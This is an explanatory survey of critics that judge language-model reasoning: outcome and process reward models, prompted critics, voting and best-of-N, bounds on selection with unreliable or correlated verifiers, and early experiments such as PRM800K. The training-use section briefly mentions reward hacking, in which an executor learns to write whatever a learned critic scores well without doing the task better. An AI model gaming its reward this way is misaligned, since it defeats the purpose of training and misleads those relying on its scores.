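# Whether accurate reasoning needs fine-tuned critics: trained verifiers, prompted critics, and stronger models that guide weaker ones

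## What a critic does and what it would mean to need one

Large language models answer questions in mathematics, science and programming by writing out their working, which often contains mistakes. A critic is a model that judges another model's reasoning, with a score or in words. A fine-tuned critic is an existing model that a developer has trained further for this job, using solutions that people or programs have marked right or wrong. A prompted critic is a general-purpose model given only an instruction to judge. The model that produces the answer is the executor (some papers call it the actor or the generator), and it is usually the weaker and cheaper of the two.

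Fine-tuning a critic takes labelled data and compute. A fine-tuned critic is needed for a purpose only if no prompted critic, vote or simple automatic check reaches the same accuracy with similar data and compute. It may be needed for one purpose but not another, since picking the best of thirty finished solutions is a different task from supplying the reward while a model trains.

### How a chain of reasoning goes wrong

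A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, picks one, and appends it. When the model reasons, it writes a series of steps, and each step becomes part of the input to the next. If line three contains a wrong number, line four uses it as if it were correct.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured how much an early error lowers accuracy on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They took correct conclusions written by two reasoning models, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and used the remaining text as the first step of a new attempt. The two models then finished correctly 94.8% and 71.4% of the time. When the researchers changed the answer inside that text by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5% and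 37.0%. The first step was close to a whole solution, so the drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary error in the first line.

An error also makes later errors more likely. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. Even at a constant 3.1%, a twenty-step chain would be error-free only about 53% of the time.

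However, late errors can do more damage than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, planting a wrong number in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for the second step. An error in the last step does more damage because no later step can correct it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes errors that often start early and grow through steps that each follow sensibly from the one before. It also finds that generating a new continuation from the point where the error began sometimes corrects the reasoning, so a critic is useful to the extent that it can find that point.

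### Kinds of critic

Take a small problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 3 pencils to each of its 35 pupils, and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does it take in? An executor writes:

1. 6 × 24 = 144 pencils bought.
2. 35 × 3 = 105 pencils given away.
3. 144 − 105 = 49 pencils left.
4. 49 × 2 = 98, so the school takes in 98 dollars.

Step three should give 39, and the right answer is 78 dollars. Here is how different critics might judge the solution (the scores are illustrative).

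| Critic | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | 0.06 for the whole solution |
| Process reward model (PRM) | 0.98, 0.97, 0.04, 0.03 for the four steps |
| Generative critic, judging the outcome | "105 from 144 leaves 39, so 98 cannot be right. Correct? No." |
| Generative critic, judging steps | "Step 1 correct. Step 2 correct. Step 3: 105 + 49 is 154, so this is incorrect." |
| Prompted critic | Any of these formats, from a general model that only received instructions |

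An ORM is a fine-tuned critic that gives one score to a complete solution. Its training labels are easy to produce when the correct answer is known. In the example, 98 does not match 78, so the solution is labelled "wrong". A PRM is a fine-tuned critic that scores each step, and it learns from step labels, which mark individual steps as correct or not. To compare whole solutions with a PRM, its user has to combine the step scores into one number. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score, which is 0.03 here, and reports that using the average, the product or the last score instead made only a marginal difference.

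A generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To get a score from it, Lee and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" at the point of the verdict, then average over several written judgments. Usage varies, and *ScalePRM* (2025) applies "generative" even to a model that answers only Yes or No. A critic can be both generative and prompted, since the first term describes how it judges and the second how it was made. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used a prompted generative critic alongside fine-tuned ones. They trained the fine-tuned critics on judgments by GPT-4o, a stronger model that was given the reference solutions.

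Step four of the pencil solution is awkward to label because it correctly multiplies a wrong number. Lee and colleagues follow the common convention of counting everything after the first mistake as wrong, and they stop training at that mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards the later steps. Step labels and outcome labels can also disagree. If the executor had made a second mistake and written 49 × 2 = 78, the outcome label would be "correct" even though step three was wrong.

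People can label steps by hand. A program can estimate the labels by having a model continue from a given step many times and recording the share of continuations that reach the known answer. For this solution, that share would drop sharply after step three. Another language model can also label the steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that automatic labels are more plentiful than human labels but more prone to error.

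### Reinforcement learning and the other "critic"

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In the standard notation (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*), a system in state *s* takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, and its policy π gives the probability of each action. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward often comes only once, at the end. Training samples answers, scores them, and shifts the model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more probable. The weights shift in the direction of the policy gradient, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives as the average, over sampled answers, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log probability, log π.

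Raw rewards are a noisy signal, because a reward of 1 on an easy problem carries little information. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second model to predict how much reward is still to come, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as "the expected sum of rewards" from a given state onward. They then reinforce an action according to how far the result exceeds the prediction. The traditional name for this second model is also "critic", and another name is "value model".

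The two senses of "critic" are easy to confuse. In the pencil problem, a value model might forecast a reward of 0.9 after step two and 0.1 after step three. Those forecasts apply to one executor at one stage of its training. If the executor later learned to go back and check its subtractions, the forecast after step three would rise, even though the step would be just as wrong. The distinction is less clear when a PRM learns from the success rates of continuations, because those rates are themselves a kind of forecast. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still calls such a model a PRM if its training uses a label for each step. The same book explains GRPO, a training method that has no value model and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. GRPO therefore has no critic in the actor-critic sense, but it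 still needs a source of reward. From here on, "critic" means a judge of reasoning, and "value model" means a predictor of future reward.

### What people use critics for

The simplest use of a critic is to choose among finished answers. An executor picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts give different solutions. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer and uses no critic. If five attempts at the pencil problem end in 78, 98, 78, 88 and 78, the vote returns 78. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that a critic scores highest. A weighted vote combines the two methods by adding up the critic's scores for each distinct answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

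Voting relies on correct chains agreeing while wrong ones scatter, so it fails when many samples share one misconception, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting chose correctly 99.1% of the time on a number puzzle and 99.7% on GSM8K when most samples were right, but did no better than a random pick when most were wrong. A critic can therefore improve on voting when the majority is wrong and at least one sample is right, but it must avoid overturning correct majorities on other problems.

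That second condition is hard to meet. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on AIME 2025 with 32 solutions per problem. Accuracy was 51.9% for a single answer, 66.6% for the vote and 60.8% for best-of-N with a small fine-tuned critic. The weighted vote, using the same critic, reached 68.8%.

A critic can also steer a solution while the executor is still writing it. In guided search, the executor proposes several versions of the next step, the critic scores them, and the executor continues from the best. After step two of the pencil problem, the executor might propose 39, 49 and 249, and the critic has only one subtraction to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a beam search that keeps the *k* best partial solutions at each step, ranked by the executor's log-probability plus a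 weighted critic score.

Steering can reach solutions that the executor would rarely write unaided, which choosing among finished answers cannot do. The drawback, according to Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, is that a noisy critic now prunes at every step, and the surviving chains may all converge on the same plausible mistake. They also point out that a line that merely restates the question is correct but does not advance the solution. Their method therefore pairs the step score with a second fine-tuned model that estimates whether the partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

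In revision, the critic comments on an attempt and the executor rewrites it. A score of 0.04 on step three shows where the problem is, but a comment that 105 and 49 make 154 also shows what to correct. The comments can also come from the executor itself or from a program that runs the code. Each round uses compute for a critique and a new answer, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) compares revision with an executor that samples more answers.

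The remaining use is in training, where the critic's score becomes the reward. The executor's weights then retain the benefit, so the critic doesn't have to run when a user later asks a question. A PRM can credit steps one and two and penalise step three, whereas an outcome score would penalise the whole solution. The alternative, used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is a rule-based reward, a fixed check such as matching a known answer or passing a set of tests. Training against any learned critic risks reward hacking, because over many updates the executor can learn to write whatever scores well without doing the task better.

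### How a stronger model can shape a weaker one's work

A stronger model can plan, score or criticise the executor's work. All three can be training-free, meaning that they don't change any model's weights for the purpose, even if they use extra computation when answering.

A planner works before there is anything to judge, so it is not strictly a critic, though it may make one unnecessary. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), weak models wrote code for graphics processors from either their own plans or a strong model's. The strong model's plans consistently raised the share of code that ran successfully, and more so when both models came from the same family. A stronger model can also score the weaker model's candidates to rank them, as in best-of-N or guided search, or criticise an attempt by reading it and saying what to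 change.

These channels differ in how much of the stronger model's solution they can give the weaker model. A score on a finished answer reveals very little of it, but a plan or a written critique can contain nearly all of it, in which case the weaker model is mostly copying.

### Three comparisons for any claimed gain

The executor alone, answering once, is the baseline that every study reports. A critic that cannot beat it is doing harm.

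It is much harder for a critic to beat the executor when the executor can spend the same compute on majority voting. Singhi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned generative critic matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it wrote 32 judgments for each solution. With those judgments included, the critic needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Critics that return only a number need far less compute: Montgomery and colleagues found that scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the compute used to write them, whereas one written judgment per solution from a large generative critic took over 50% more compute than the solutions themselves. The comparison therefore most disadvantages critics that write out their judgments, as most prompted critics do.

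"The same computing" also depends on which tokens are counted. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the critic used as much computing as 8 extra attempts by the executor if only output tokens counted, and as much as 19 if the text it had to read counted too.

The comparison that studies most often leave out is the stronger model answering alone. A capable critic may solve the problem itself and pick the candidate that matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this with questions about long videos. An executor, Qwen3.5-27B, gave eight answers to each question, and other models either chose among the eight or answered without seeing them.

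| Critic and benchmark | Majority of 8 | Critic alone | Critic choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1, TempCompass | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |

Phi-3.5-V, a weak model, gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still scored below the vote. Muse Spark beat the vote by eight points, but it scored slightly higher when it ignored the executor entirely, so its result is not evidence that selection helps. Only GPT-5.6 Sol beat every comparison, including the executor's single-answer score of 55.6%. Doubling the samples to sixteen would not have closed the gap, since the vote then scored 59.0%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's margin is no longer statistically significant under stricter scoring that credits only answers already among the candidates, after correction for the number of tests.

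A method can be less accurate than the stronger model alone and still be worth using because it costs less. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a cheap executor consults a stronger model at selected moments while fixing real software bugs. The executor alone solved 18.0% of the tasks for $11.48, the stronger model alone solved 62.0% for $45.90, and the executor with advice solved 48.0% for $22.09.

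## Theory: what step labels can add, and how far an unreliable critic can take you

Step labels take far more work to produce than outcome labels. Estimating them by running eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution means generating 80 continuations. Several theoretical results address whether step labels carry information that outcomes lack. Others give the accuracy attainable with an imperfect critic, regardless of how it was made.

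### When outcomes are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from two datasets of solutions, where each solution is *H* steps long. One dataset records a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for every step, and the other records only the total of those rewards for each solution. To learn from totals, the method uses least squares to choose, from a set of candidate step-reward functions, the one whose sums best fit the recorded totals. This gives an estimated reward for every step, which any algorithm designed for step rewards can use.

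The danger is that errors cancel. A fitted function might be too generous about step two and too harsh about step three, yet give the right totals on the recorded solutions. A model trained against it could then drift towards solutions where the errors no longer cancel. The main theorem limits how far this can go. Let *J*(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) its expected reward under the fitted function. With *n* recorded solutions and |*R*| candidate functions, with probability at least 1 − δ and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

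|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|*R*|/δ) / n )

Here the coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest ratio, across all steps and states, between how often π takes a step in a state and how often the policy that generated the dataset took it. The proof works because many solutions pass through the same state, with beginnings and endings that vary independently. Errors in the two parts therefore cannot cancel every time, so a bad fit would give wrong totals for some solutions.

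The data needed to learn from true step rewards also grows with C(π), so learning from outcome data requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in *H*, the number of steps. For a twenty-step problem, the number of solutions needed might be multiplied by some power of 20, but not by 2^20.

The condition that makes this bound useful fails for language models. Suppose each of twenty steps offers two options, the options in the dataset were chosen at random, and the trained policy always takes the first. If a state records only the step number, C(π) is 2. But a language model's state is the whole text so far, so only one recorded solution in 2^20 follows the trained policy to the end, and C(π) is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions in this case. Standard guarantees for step rewards contain the same coefficient,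 so they are also weak here, and the theorem's weakness is not an argument for step labels.

The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset from one unchanging policy. Reinforcement learning on reasoning usually samples new solutions from a model as its weights change, and Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap between outcome feedback and per-step feedback in this online setting, but also gives an outcome-only algorithm that learns efficiently under its own coverage condition.

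The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. A right-or-wrong mark can meet the second condition trivially if every step except the last gets zero. But then the guarantee covers only the estimated value of a policy, not the marks on individual steps. A solution can total 1 and still contain a wrong step, like the pencil solution that reaches 78 through two mistakes. A critic used for guided search or revision has to find that step, and the equivalence result doesn't guarantee that it will.

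### Success rates as step rewards

The success rate of continuations from a step is usually written Q(*s*, *a*), the expected final reward if some policy μ writes the rest after step *a*. V(*s*) is the same expectation before the step, and the advantage, Q − V, is how much the step changed that expectation.

Jia and colleagues prove that a model trained to maximise the advantages has the same best policy as one trained on the true reward. Using Q as the reward can change the best policy, and they construct a problem where the resulting policy falls short of the maximum reward by at least a third of it.

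A two-step example shows why. From the start, μ succeeds 50% of the time. A safe first step leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, whatever the second step is. After a riskier first step, μ succeeds only 20% of the time because it usually misses the one good second step, which would guarantee success.

| Route | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opening | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 70% |
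| Bold opening, good second step | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 100% |

Adding up Q counts the same early chance of success more than once. Adding up advantages cancels the intermediate terms, leaving the final success rate minus the starting one. Both scores rank alternative next steps from the same point identically, since V(*s*) is the same for all of them. A PRM trained on success rates may therefore work in guided search but still be a poor training reward.

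### Step scores from an outcome model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores by changing how an ORM represents its score. Instead of outputting a number directly, theirs computes the score of a solution *y* from two language models:

r(*y*) = β log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ]

π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, π is the copy in training, and β is a positive constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training raises r for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, using outcome labels only.

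A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for each token, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

r(*y*) = Σ β log [ π(yᵢ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

Let q_t be the part of this sum that covers the first *t* tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q_t = β log E[ exp( r(*y*)/β ) ]

where the average E runs over all the ways π_ref might complete the solution from token *t* onward. The proof is short. By definition, exp(r(*y*)/β) is the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*). It splits into a ratio for the first *t* tokens, which is the same for every completion, and a ratio π(*c*)/π_ref(*c*) for the completion *c*. Averaging the second ratio over π_ref's completions gives Σ π_ref(*c*) · π(*c*)/π_ref(*c*) = Σ π(*c*) = 1. Only the ratio for the first *t* tokens is left, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

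So q_t is a kind of average of the outcome scores still reachable from a partial solution, one that gives more weight to the higher scores. A step's score is the change in q_t over that step, which has the same form as an advantage. In the pencil problem, if π_ref gave "49" a probability of 0.20 at step three and π gave it 0.02, that token would add 0.05 × log 0.1, or about −0.115.

The identity is just algebra, though, and holds for any two language models. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every step scores zero. The identity guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own outcome scores, but whether they drop at the actual mistake depends on what the model has learned in training.

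The evidence that implicit models are useful comes from best-of-N on MATH, a set of competition problems. Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over three executors and three values of N. Their best implicit model reached 50.4%, against 47.8% for a PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations. Another version, trained with a plain right-or-wrong loss, reached 48.4%, and the continuation-based PRM took 38.8 times as much compute to build. Adding the continuation labels to the implicit model did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and their method of adding them may have been poor.

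An implicit PRM is still a fine-tuned critic, because it needs training even though it doesn't need step labels. PRIME and other training runs have since used implicit PRM scores as rewards.

### What counts as a verifier

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) use "verifier" to mean any source of reward for a model's own solutions, including a rule-based reward or a learned critic. Their theoretical result is therefore not an argument for critics specifically, although it sounds like one. A "verifier-free" method trains a model to imitate an expert's worked solutions. It still counts as verifier-free when a check on the final answer has filtered those solutions, because the training itself uses no reward.

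The paper measures success within a budget of *H* tokens. Once a solution reaches the right answer, it earns 1 for every token left, so quick solutions score higher. Each method gets *n* examples, either expert solutions to copy or the model's own solutions with rewards. The separation needs two conditions. Solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they use (heterogeneity), and the starting model must have a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its own average (anti-concentration).

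Under these conditions, any imitation method can fall short of the best expert by an amount of order *H*/√*n*, while a simple reward-based method falls short by order *H*/*n*. Ignoring constants, these terms are 100 and 1 when *n* and *H* are both 10,000, and 200 and 1 when both are 40,000. An imitator has to reproduce both slow and fast solutions, whereas a reward distinguishes between them.

In experiments on MATH with small Llama models, best-of-N with a trained ORM used test-time compute eight times as efficiently as imitating search traces. Imitation did better on problems where solutions varied little, partly because the ORM made mistakes.

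The theorem limits the expert to solutions that the starting model could plausibly write itself, so it does not settle how well a weak model can do by copying a much stronger one. Setlur and colleagues tested one such case, s1, a model fine-tuned on reasoning from Google's Gemini, and best-of-N with a trained ORM beat it at equal compute. Their result supports checking solutions in some way. When the training problems have known answers, a rule-based reward can do this without a fine-tuned critic.

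### The ceiling on selection

A new question has no answer key, so a critic that picks among finished answers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an executor is right 30% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers (27/41) are right.

Further sampling cannot change that ratio. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws *N* answers and submits a random one of those the critic accepts:

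S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here *a* is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted (0.27), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.41). The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the ceiling is *a/s*.

| Answers sampled | At least one is right | Submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.5% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 65.9% |

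With a perfect critic, the last two columns would match. A critic that gives graded scores can exceed the 66% ceiling if its highest scores are especially reliable. Iyengar shows that best-of-N converges to the accuracy of the answers at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the average for accepted answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, apply this to weak executors. If a stronger model is right 70% of the time on one attempt, the weaker executor in this example cannot match it by resampling, however many samples it draws. They tested this on two programming benchmarks, using each benchmark's original tests as the critic and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and several models could not have matched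 one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

This is compatible with *Variation in Verification* (2025), which finds that critics reject the mistakes of weak executors more easily because those mistakes more often include surface errors such as self-contradictions. A stronger executor's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If it is right 60% of the time and the critic accepts 30% of its wrong answers instead of 20%, an accepted answer is right 82% of the time.

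Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes long searches worse than the simple formula suggests. Stroebl and colleagues treat tasks as either easy or hard, with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13%, and 58% of tasks are easy. The tests accept all right programs and a quarter of wrong ones. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one accepted on the second. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even if computing was free.

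### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

One remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if every check passes. If the checks err independently, each pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 3 to 7 and reach about 790 to 1 after five passes, so an accepted answer is right 99.9% of the time. But the system also rejects 41% of right answers, because a right answer passes all five checks with probability 0.9^5. On average, it needs 5.6 solutions and about 12 checks to accept one. Systems that check a mathematical proof many times rely on this multiplication.

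But a critic that misses an error once may well miss it again. For example, a critic with the same 20% false-accept rate might have a blind spot that makes it accept a tenth of all wrong answers every time. That would account for half of its false accepts, and chance would account for the rest.

| Checks required | Errors independent | Half of false accepts shared | All false accepts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
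| 1 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 75.8% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59.9% | 42.8% |

Accuracy after one check is the same whether false accepts are shared or independent. When half of them are shared, accuracy peaks at two checks and then falls, because further checks keep removing right answers but never remove the wrong answers that all checks accept.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general theory. Let *f* be the chance that one check accepts a particular wrong answer, and let it vary from one wrong answer to another. If *p* is the executor's accuracy and the critic never rejects a right answer, then after *k* passes

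P(right) = p / ( p + (1 − p) · E[f^k] )

Assuming independence would replace E[f^k], the average of the *k*th powers, with the *k*th power of the average, which is smaller whenever *f* varies. The errors that survive early checks are the ones most likely to pass later ones. If a share *b* of wrong answers always passes, accuracy cannot exceed p/(p + (1 − p)b), which is 81% in the example even with no false rejections. Correlated verdicts lower accuracy even when no error is certain to pass. In Han's worked case, where two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3, five checks give 95.3% accuracy instead of the 99.8% expected under independence.

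Measured correlations are high. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority vote of more judges lowered the ceiling on MATH-500, because it multiplied false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. It did not lower the ceiling on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Han cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent votes.

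A checker can also repeat its errors across different answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem. The eight attempts therefore gave as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent attempts would (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

A model is particularly unreliable when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

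Han concludes that changing the source of the check, for instance to another model family or a tool, helps more than repeating it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) offers some support. Its method of combining many imperfect critics reduced, by an average of 14.5%, the gap between having a right answer among the samples and choosing it. A critic fine-tuned from a copy of the executor may inherit the executor's blind spots, whereas an untrained critic from another family may not. Neither is certain, since the panel of nine judges also spanned several families.

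### What the formulas leave to experiment

These results indicate that the false-accept rate matters most, though they don't predict a real critic's error rates. In the running example, halving the false-accept rate from 20% to 10% would raise the ceiling on selection from 66% to 79%, while accepting every right answer would raise it only to 68%. So the useful comparison between fine-tuned and prompted critics is how often each accepts the wrong answers that a given executor writes, and how much those false accepts overlap from one check to the next.

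There is less theory about critics that judge unfinished work. Setlur and colleagues leave open whether step rewards beat outcome rewards once a model has either. For guided search, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that an earlier proof of the benefits of step-level checking assumed a perfect critic. The paper analyses imperfect critics by allowing the search to backtrack, but only measurement can show how quickly a real PRM's mistakes accumulate over a long solution.

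## Experiments with critics trained on labelled answers and steps

The claim that accurate reasoning needs a fine-tuned critic comes largely from experiments published between 2021 and 2023. Their executors were far weaker than today's, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments established how to train a critic and what to compare it with. Later teams repeated the methods with stronger executors and usually got smaller gains.

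### Critics trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained an ORM on it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and trained the critic on those solutions, labelled by whether their final answers were correct. At test time they used best-of-100. With 6 billion parameters each, the executor and critic together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so adding the critic improved accuracy about as much as making the executor 30 times larger.

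That comparison favoured the critic, because the small executor had 100 attempts and the large one had only one. Majority voting over the same 100 solutions was not yet a standard baseline. A year later, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) reported an error rate of 45.0% for the 175-billion-parameter version with a critic. Their own 70-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, had an error rate of 41.5% with five worked examples in its prompt and a vote over 96 answers.

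Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that the critic often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning, because a large executor with a small critic did much better than a small executor with a large critic. When trained on few problems, the critic gave no benefit, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned anything general about correct solutions.

### Step labels from people

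Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K to compare outcome labels with step labels. Their annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the executor's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the executor would have to undo to reach the right answer. That step and every later one counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

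They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of right answers that the executor had reached through at least one wrong step. The same fine-tuned executor wrote the 96 solutions behind every row here.

| How the final answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Vote weighted by an ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
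| Vote weighted by a PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The paper's headline result, a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares an earlier system built on a different and much larger model with an executor that the team had trained further against an ORM, without step labels. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of step labels. In the like-for-like comparison, the ORM accounts for nearly all of the improvement and the PRM adds 0.9 points. That difference is well within the noise, since each rate is based on 200 solutions and the annotators often disagreed. The PRM's error rate was 0.5% when counting only mistakes that both annotators saw, and 6.5% when counting mistakes that either saw.

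Surprisingly, a critic trained only on final answers (an ORM) can also catch wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's running scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Their explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

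The strongest evidence for step labels came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned both executor and critics from GPT-4 and moved to the harder MATH problems. The team hired people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral (valid but misleading or unhelpful). Annotators stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To avoid paying for labels on obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, and retrained the PRM between rounds.

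For each of 500 held-out MATH problems (now called MATH-500), the executor wrote 1,860 solutions. The PRM chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time. It beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The team also tested 234 questions from newly released exams, with 100 solutions each. On 150 questions from Advanced Placement science and calculus exams, the PRM scored 84%, the vote 77% and the ORM about 72%. On 84 harder questions from the AMC mathematics contests, the PRM scored 53.2%, the vote 32.8% and the ORM 49.1%. The ORM thus did worse than the vote on the easier exams but much better on the contest problems, where right answers were more often in the minority.

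The two critics were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was ten times larger, but its solutions had not been selected for being hard to judge. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large PRM replaced the human annotators. They trained three sets of critics on identical solutions, using step labels from the large PRM, a single right-or-wrong label from the large PRM, or a check of the final answer. When choosing among 500 solutions, the critics trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. But the large PRM's single labels also worked noticeably better than the answer check, because the check marks a solution as right even when it reaches the answer by luck. Some of the advantage of step labels over an ordinary ORM therefore comes from more accurate labels rather than from labelling each step.

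Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the GSM8K result to scale. In their data, a small amount of step labelling worked about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and step labels did better only when there were many of them. Uesato and colleagues labelled 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues.

Even this PRM accepted mistakes that looked reasonable. In one published example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM missed the error in a solution that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob holds two balls of the colour he received after Alice's move and can return either.

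### Step labels from continuations

Human labelling on that scale is expensive and has to be repeated for each new subject. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with the automatic method described earlier, which labels each step by whether continuations from it (often called rollouts) reach the known answer.

In the pencil problem from the start, a model might write four continuations after the second step (105 pencils given away), three of which reach the correct answer, 78. The step's "soft" label would then be the success rate, 3/4 or 0.75. Its "hard" label would be 1, because at least one continuation succeeded.

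Both labels reflect how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a step, which is the success rate Q from the theory above, rather than whether the step itself is correct. The second step contains no mistake, and it scores 0.75 only because the model sometimes slips later. If the model corrects the wrong third step, 144 − 105 = 49, in one of four continuations, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so a critic trained on hard labels learns to accept this subtraction. On a difficult problem, a correct step can get 0 because the model can't finish the solution from there.

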